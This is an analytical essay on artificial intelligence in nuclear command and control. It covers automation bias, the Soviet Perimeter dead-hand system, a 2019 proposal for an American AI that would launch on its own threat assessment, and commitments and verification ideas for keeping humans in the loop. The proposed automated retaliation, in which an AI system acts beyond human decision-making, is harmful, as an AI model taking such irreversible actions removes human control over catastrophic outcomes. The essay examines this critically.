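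### How advice can steer a president

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, applies it to a president who sees sensor data showing an attack, must respond at once, and accepts the computer's advice to retaliate without considering alternatives. Klare also quotes Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, who expected in 2018 that commanders would come to treat an AI's suggestions as "on a par with or better than those of human advisers".

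The clearest military example in this debate is from 2003, when the Patriot, a highly automated American air defense system, shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre said that its operators were nominally in control but did not understand the system, so in practice the machine was in control. He also pointed to drivers who trusted self-driving cars because the cars handled most roads well, and who died when the cars hit barriers or trucks. These cases show that a person can be in the loop without exercising judgment. They don't show how often this happens, and Petrov is a counterexample because he distrusted his machine. Patriot crews and drivers are also in a different position from a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

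AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. It cites a finding that only 3 percent of Americans think we should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". That is a good reason to doubt that a president would knowingly let a machine choose, but it is less reassuring if the president doesn't know that AI produced the information.

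Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers this the more difficult problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). He thinks prohibiting AI from launching weapons is relatively easy. But AI in intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and planning tools will influence nuclear decisions indirectly, and the people making those decisions may not realize it. An error in one system could pass through several others before reaching the president in an assessment that doesn't mention AI. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

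Slovic and Lin go further, because their argument doesn't depend on the AI making an error. They describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and prevent any more American troop deaths. Among participants who read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those who read that it would kill 2 million, 20 times as many, support was only 4 percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent.

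The participants, who all had explicit casualty figures, later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one of the two strikes rose to 40 percent, mostly for the smaller one. A death toll of 100,000 seemed more acceptable next to 2 million.

The experiment did not involve AI, and the members of the public who answered the survey faced none of the pressures of a real crisis. Military planners can also influence a choice through the options they list. But the experiment does show that adding an option can change people's willingness to use nuclear weapons at all. With the three ranked responses, the large strike could make the smaller one look moderate, and the president would still believe that he had chosen freely.

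#### More time to think

Mineiro replies that if machines identify an incoming missile and work out its path faster than people can, AI can give the president more of the flight time to think about the response. Agahi thinks AI could help operators rule out false alarms, although it may miss the political and military context that shows whether a launch is a threat.

The best argument for AI in warning systems is that faster analysis could give the president more time to decide, which fits Hyten's view that AI should help. The extra time would matter most in a mass attack from Russia, the one case in which Hyten thought the president would be rushed. But the president would get that time only if procedures didn't speed up the decision too. Gen. Anthony Cotton, a later STRATCOM commander, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making",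 while keeping the AI subordinate to human authority.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), by Klare and Xiaodon Liang, recommends separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorize nuclear use, so that a person has to carry the results from one to the other. In the case above, officers would then assess the warning themselves before anyone showed the president a list of responses. This would take some of the time that Mineiro wants to save, but it would make the human check meaningful.

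### The all-domain network

Hyten's own plans for NC3 made such a separation harder. As vice chairman he promoted Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a project to let sensors and forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace share data at machine speed. In February 2020 an interviewer for Breaking Defense's *Nuclear C3 Goes All Domain* asked him whether NC3 would shape JADC2 or the other way around. "Yes. The answer is yes," he said, and called the two "intertwined".

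Hyten said NC3 would operate in "significant elements" of JADC2, so each had to inform the other. But NC3 would also operate partly outside JADC2 "because of the unique nature of the nuclear business". He didn't specify what would be separate. He said the Pentagon had to get both systems right, which would be a continuing challenge.

Klare criticized these remarks two months later, quoting the caveat about separate elements. He concluded that the automated systems in JADC2 would become a model for NC3, part of it, or both. In a crisis, in his view, data about conventional fighting would flow automatically into the computers that assess nuclear threats. That could raise the alert level and the risk of a hasty or accidental nuclear launch. Klare accepted that humans might keep the final authority to launch, but he expected machines to do most of the judging of the enemy's intentions and most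 of the narrowing of possible responses.

Part of this is Klare's inference. In the passage he quoted, Hyten was talking about connecting networks and didn't mention AI or say that software would assess threats or choose responses. Connecting the systems does not by itself remove the people who check a warning. But Klare was right that a rule about who makes the launch decision doesn't cover what happens to the information beforehand, and the Pentagon still aims to connect the two systems. In a 2024 paper, Klare and Liang noted that the network's plans list integration with NC3, where "appropriate", as a primary line of effort. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) still lists aligning NC3 with the all-domain network among the challenges of modernization.

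## Automatic retaliation and the rule that humans keep launch authority

The Harvard student who prompted Hyten's remark about the trigger feared that some country would build an automatic response to a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union had built most of one in the 1980s. In August 2019, nine months after Hyten's talk, two American specialists suggested that the United States might have to go further than the Soviets.

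### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders feared that a surprise strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter, their "dead hand" system, was a way to strike back even if they were dead or cut off. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Col. Valery Yarynich, who helped perfect it. According to the journalist David Hoffman in West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich cautiously shared details with the American researcher Bruce Blair in the early 1990s. Blair then revealed the system to the public in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993).

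The following sequence combines Blair's account with ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* and an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson on KPBS (2009):

1. In a crisis, the Soviet general staff switched the system on. It sent part of the codes that unlock the missiles to a radio station in a bunker.
2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
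3. If they detected any, the system tried to contact the leadership. If someone answered, it shut itself off.
4. If nobody answered, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. Once the order went out, special rockets flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting it. The nuclear missiles would then launch without any help from their own crews.

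The Soviets rehearsed the last step in November 1984. A rocket from a test site in Russia relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off toward a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. Blair writes that it looked like an unremarkable test to American intelligence.

Most writers call Perimeter semi-automatic because people had to turn it on and other people remained in the bunker. It's less clear how much those officers could decide. Hoffman writes that they might have had to make the decision to retaliate. But in Blair's account a small team only carried out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was automatic. A retired Russian colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, went further and said the system made decisions independently. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about Russian defense policy, notes that others think the designers considered sensors but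 never included them. An officer trained only to complete a procedure is probably less likely to hold back when something looks wrong than one who is free to decide.

Thompson argued that Perimeter made the world safer. Soviet leaders whose radar showed a possible attack thought they had about ten minutes to retaliate before they died. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to find out whether the attack was real, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. This would explain why Moscow kept the system secret, although Yarynich thought the secrecy was stupid, since a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it. Blair worried more about an accidental launch. He also pointed out that the United States had a less technical version. From the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, some commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and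 saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

Perimeter probably still exists. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was on duty, but adds that its capabilities are unknown. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, later said that it had been improved, but that by the time it activated, Russia would have few missiles left.

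### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther taught courses on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for the US Air Force, and Curtis McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. They published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* on the website War on the Rocks. Air University, the Air Force's education center, also carries the article. Their argument has three premises.

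First, warning time is shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, long-range missiles take about 30 minutes, and a hypersonic cruise missile fired from nearby might take six. Stealthy cruise missiles might reach the command system before anyone noticed them. Second, this might leave a president too little time to respond, especially if the first warheads had damaged his links to advisers and forces. Third, deterrence depends on an enemy believing that retaliation is certain. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the United States might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions". The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

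Lowther and McGiffin also listed three alternatives: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, and deployments that would put Russia and China under the same time pressure. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that the choice among the options was not their primary concern. But they said an AI system would have to be "far more" than an automated dead man's switch, because it would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat".

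Unlike Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions and silence from Moscow and then left a last step to officers, the American system could launch while the missiles were still in the air. It could therefore start a war over a false alarm that Perimeter would not have responded to, because nothing had exploded.

Hyten's answer at Harvard rules out automatic retaliation even if the president chose the responses beforehand. In U.S. Strategic Command's transcript, he says that a person has to decide that the response "is now required". A president who approves a plan in January can't know then whether a warning in June will be real, or whether the enemy's leader will be on the phone trying to explain it.

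### Is there too little time?

Hyten had already disputed the first premise when he said that only a mass attack from Russia would leave the president just a few minutes to decide. He reasoned that after any other attack, enough American weapons would survive to respond with "overwhelming firepower". An enemy would need almost its whole arsenal to destroy 400 missile silos, and it could not find the submarines. He did worry about hypersonic weapons, but his remedy was satellites in low orbit that could track them and show who had launched them.

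This only partly answers Lowther and McGiffin, because Hyten was talking about whether the weapons would survive, and Lowther and McGiffin were also worried about the president and the communications. A few cruise missiles fired at Washington from a submarine would not be a mass attack, but they might kill the president before he could make a decision. Automation would not necessarily help, because it speeds up the decision, and the difficulty with a stealthy missile is detecting it.

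O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, examined each of the new Russian weapons. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but O'Brien said it is slower over a long flight and so gives the president more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can't reach STRATCOM's headquarters in landlocked Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles threaten Washington, but they have for decades. Vladimir Putin had said openly that the new weapons were meant to get past American missile defenses, which suggests that their main purpose was not to kill the president before he could act.

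O'Brien also doubted that software could interpret the evidence. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer that plays the board game Go at champion level, but a Go player can always see where the pieces are. In a war, the enemy would attack American sensors and feed them false data. O'Brien preferred cheaper ways to keep someone in command, such as mobile command posts or an Air Force One that can refuel in the air. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", as Britain's already do, with a leader's sealed instructions for use if the government is gone.

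The political scientist Michael Horowitz raised two further objections in *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. First, no country has fired nuclear missiles at another, so engineers would have to train the system entirely on simulated attacks. Second, a country with a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, "can probably absorb" some loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike comes only after a first one has landed.

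*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that the more a country fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more attractive risky automation becomes, which helps to explain why the Soviets built a dead hand. A Carnegie Endowment (2019) proposal called "decide under attack" would ease the time pressure without automation by letting the president order a delayed response, instead of having to choose between firing at once and perhaps not responding at all.

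Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI center, told a conference in September 2019 that he had read the article. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*. He said no one would find a stronger supporter of military AI than him, but he called nuclear command the "one area where I pause". His center had no part in modernizing NC3.

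Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had turned the earlier article into a straw man. He wrote that its title was deliberately provocative and that AI was only one of four possibilities. He still thought the new weapons threatened the command system. He also argued that critics expected AI to be perfect although people make mistakes too, and that its current limits might not last "one, five, or ten years".

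Lowther was right about the last point. AI has improved enormously since 2019, so O'Brien's doubts about its ability to handle ambiguous data are less convincing now. But Lowther asserted that the new weapons were a serious threat without answering O'Brien's specific points about them. Better AI also doesn't change submarines' ability to retaliate later. As long as they can, the United States would gain little from a machine that launches within minutes, and would risk a mistaken launch.

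### Automation as a threat

Perimeter and the American proposal were both meant to deter an attack. A country might also automate its weapons to make a threat more believable. It is hard to convincingly threaten nuclear war over a small country, because everyone knows that carrying out the threat could be suicidal. A machine that would launch regardless removes the doubt about whether the country would follow through.

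In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this on more than 100 members of the British Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Each was randomly assigned either a version in which an automated system would launch if Russian sensors detected the intervention, or one in which people controlled the weapons as usual.

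Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the automated threat. Members of Parliament (MPs) were nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer.

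The parliamentary result is weak evidence by itself. If about half of the politicians read each version, each group had only about 50 people, and chance could easily produce a nine-point gap in a simple comparison. Readers of the automated version also learned from the scenario that the system existed. A real government would have to persuade its enemies of that without showing them the software, and it would have a reason to bluff.

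Still, the study shows that Hyten's rule may have a drawback he didn't mention, because a country that promises human control gives up whatever advantage an automated threat would bring. Schwartz and Horowitz think NATO countries should accept that drawback, given the risks of malfunction and hacking.

### From Hyten's position to government policy

Hyten's position became written US policy in 2022, but there is little evidence that he was the reason. O'Brien's reply, the *Bulletin* article and the article they were answering don't cite him, and Breaking Defense's report of Shanahan's answer doesn't mention him. Most documented uses of his words are by researchers. Rautenbach and Klare quoted him on AI and command networks, and Sagan and Weiner quoted him on illegal orders.

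The principle was also older than his remarks. Lowther and McGiffin themselves wrote that American leaders had long been reluctant to hand launch decisions to machines. When the United States, Britain and France promised human control in August 2022, they described it as "consistent with long-standing policy". Hyten stated a view already common in the Pentagon, earlier and more bluntly than the official documents did.

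Gen. Anthony Cotton, who took over STRATCOM in December 2022, said much the same. "We must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us," he told a conference in October 2024, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. The article mentions Hyten only as a predecessor who had also talked about modernizing NC3. A month later, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*, Cotton denied that he wanted AI to decide on nuclear war, as some people had thought, and said that STRATCOM would never have a machine like the one that controls the missiles in the film *WarGames*. He wanted AI to help him give the president options in minutes instead of hours.

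The main commitments differ in what they cover. These are taken from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*:

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for those actions, whether the president is starting or ending nuclear use |
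| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions |
| February 2026 | India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
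| May 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" |

The most important word is "informing," because it extends the American promise to the warnings and advice that reach a president, which Hyten's remark about the trigger did not cover. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision, so their statement would allow a machine to assess the warning and rank the responses as long as a person made the final choice. Congress's clause covers carrying out the decision but not the information behind it.

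Congress also worded Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 as a policy about what AI "should not" do. In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and several House members introduced a stricter bill that would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

#### The position in December 2026

Section 1638 remains the clearest statement of the rule in US law, and the Trump administration repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop in its May 2026 report to the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), Trump also signed a memorandum on 5 June telling the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping it controllable. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its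 directive on autonomous weapons so that AI would respect the chain of command.

STRATCOM's commander, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help analyze "vast data streams". Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes this as a sign of how far AI has entered nuclear operations. Using AI this way doesn't contradict the administration's promise to keep humans "in the loop" if people check the results. But the published promise doesn't specify whether "in the loop" means an officer who examines the sensor data or one who approves a summary in a few seconds.

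Russia has accepted the principle only in its own statements. In its May 2026 report it called human judgment in nuclear matters an "immutable constant", and in 2024 it told the United Nations that human control was an important constraint on military AI. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the term has no clear legal definition. It has made no joint statement with Washington like the one from Biden and Xi. Its promise is compatible with Perimeter, because Moscow can say that human judgment is decisive if officers in the bunker take the last step.

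In its latest statement, a November 2025 government paper, China says people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons under their control. Britain, France and Pakistan also support human control. The Arms Control Association lists no commitment from Israel or North Korea.

International efforts to go further have stalled. The first version of an American declaration on military AI in 2023 included human control of nuclear weapons, but Kimball notes that the current version doesn't. The declaration is still in place, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, but seems to get little attention.

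### Making the promise checkable

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that their command systems would stay under human control and would not start a nuclear launch by themselves. Several proposals in 2026 were more specific. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants governments to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch systems, much as Klare and Liang had recommended. He also wants "firebreaks" that automatically block any step toward nuclear use until a person approves it, and a ban on AI-assisted software choosing nuclear targets, either in war plans or during a war.

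These rules would settle cases that "human in the loop" leaves unclear. The last rule would bar a STRATCOM planner from asking an AI system to suggest new targets after the first missile exchange, even if the president had to approve every strike.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also calls for militaries to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and for independent audits. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) likewise argues that security agreements should turn the principle into working safeguards. Schwartz and Horowitz propose that countries ban automated launch both by treaty and in their own laws.

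The main difficulty with such a treaty is verifying compliance, which Schwartz and Horowitz admit would be extremely hard, if not impossible. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they would need access to a country's most secret command system to see whether software could send a launch order. Even then, engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. A physical gap between the warning and launch systems would be easier to inspect, but few governments would let a rival check for it.

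The United States could audit its own warning system without waiting for a treaty. Auditors with the right clearances could trace a warning from the satellite to the president and record where AI handled it, who checked the result, and how long that person had. They could also run exercises with false warnings and count how often officers caught them. Congress would learn whether the people assigned to check the AI's results were really doing so, though the audit couldn't reassure Russia or China.
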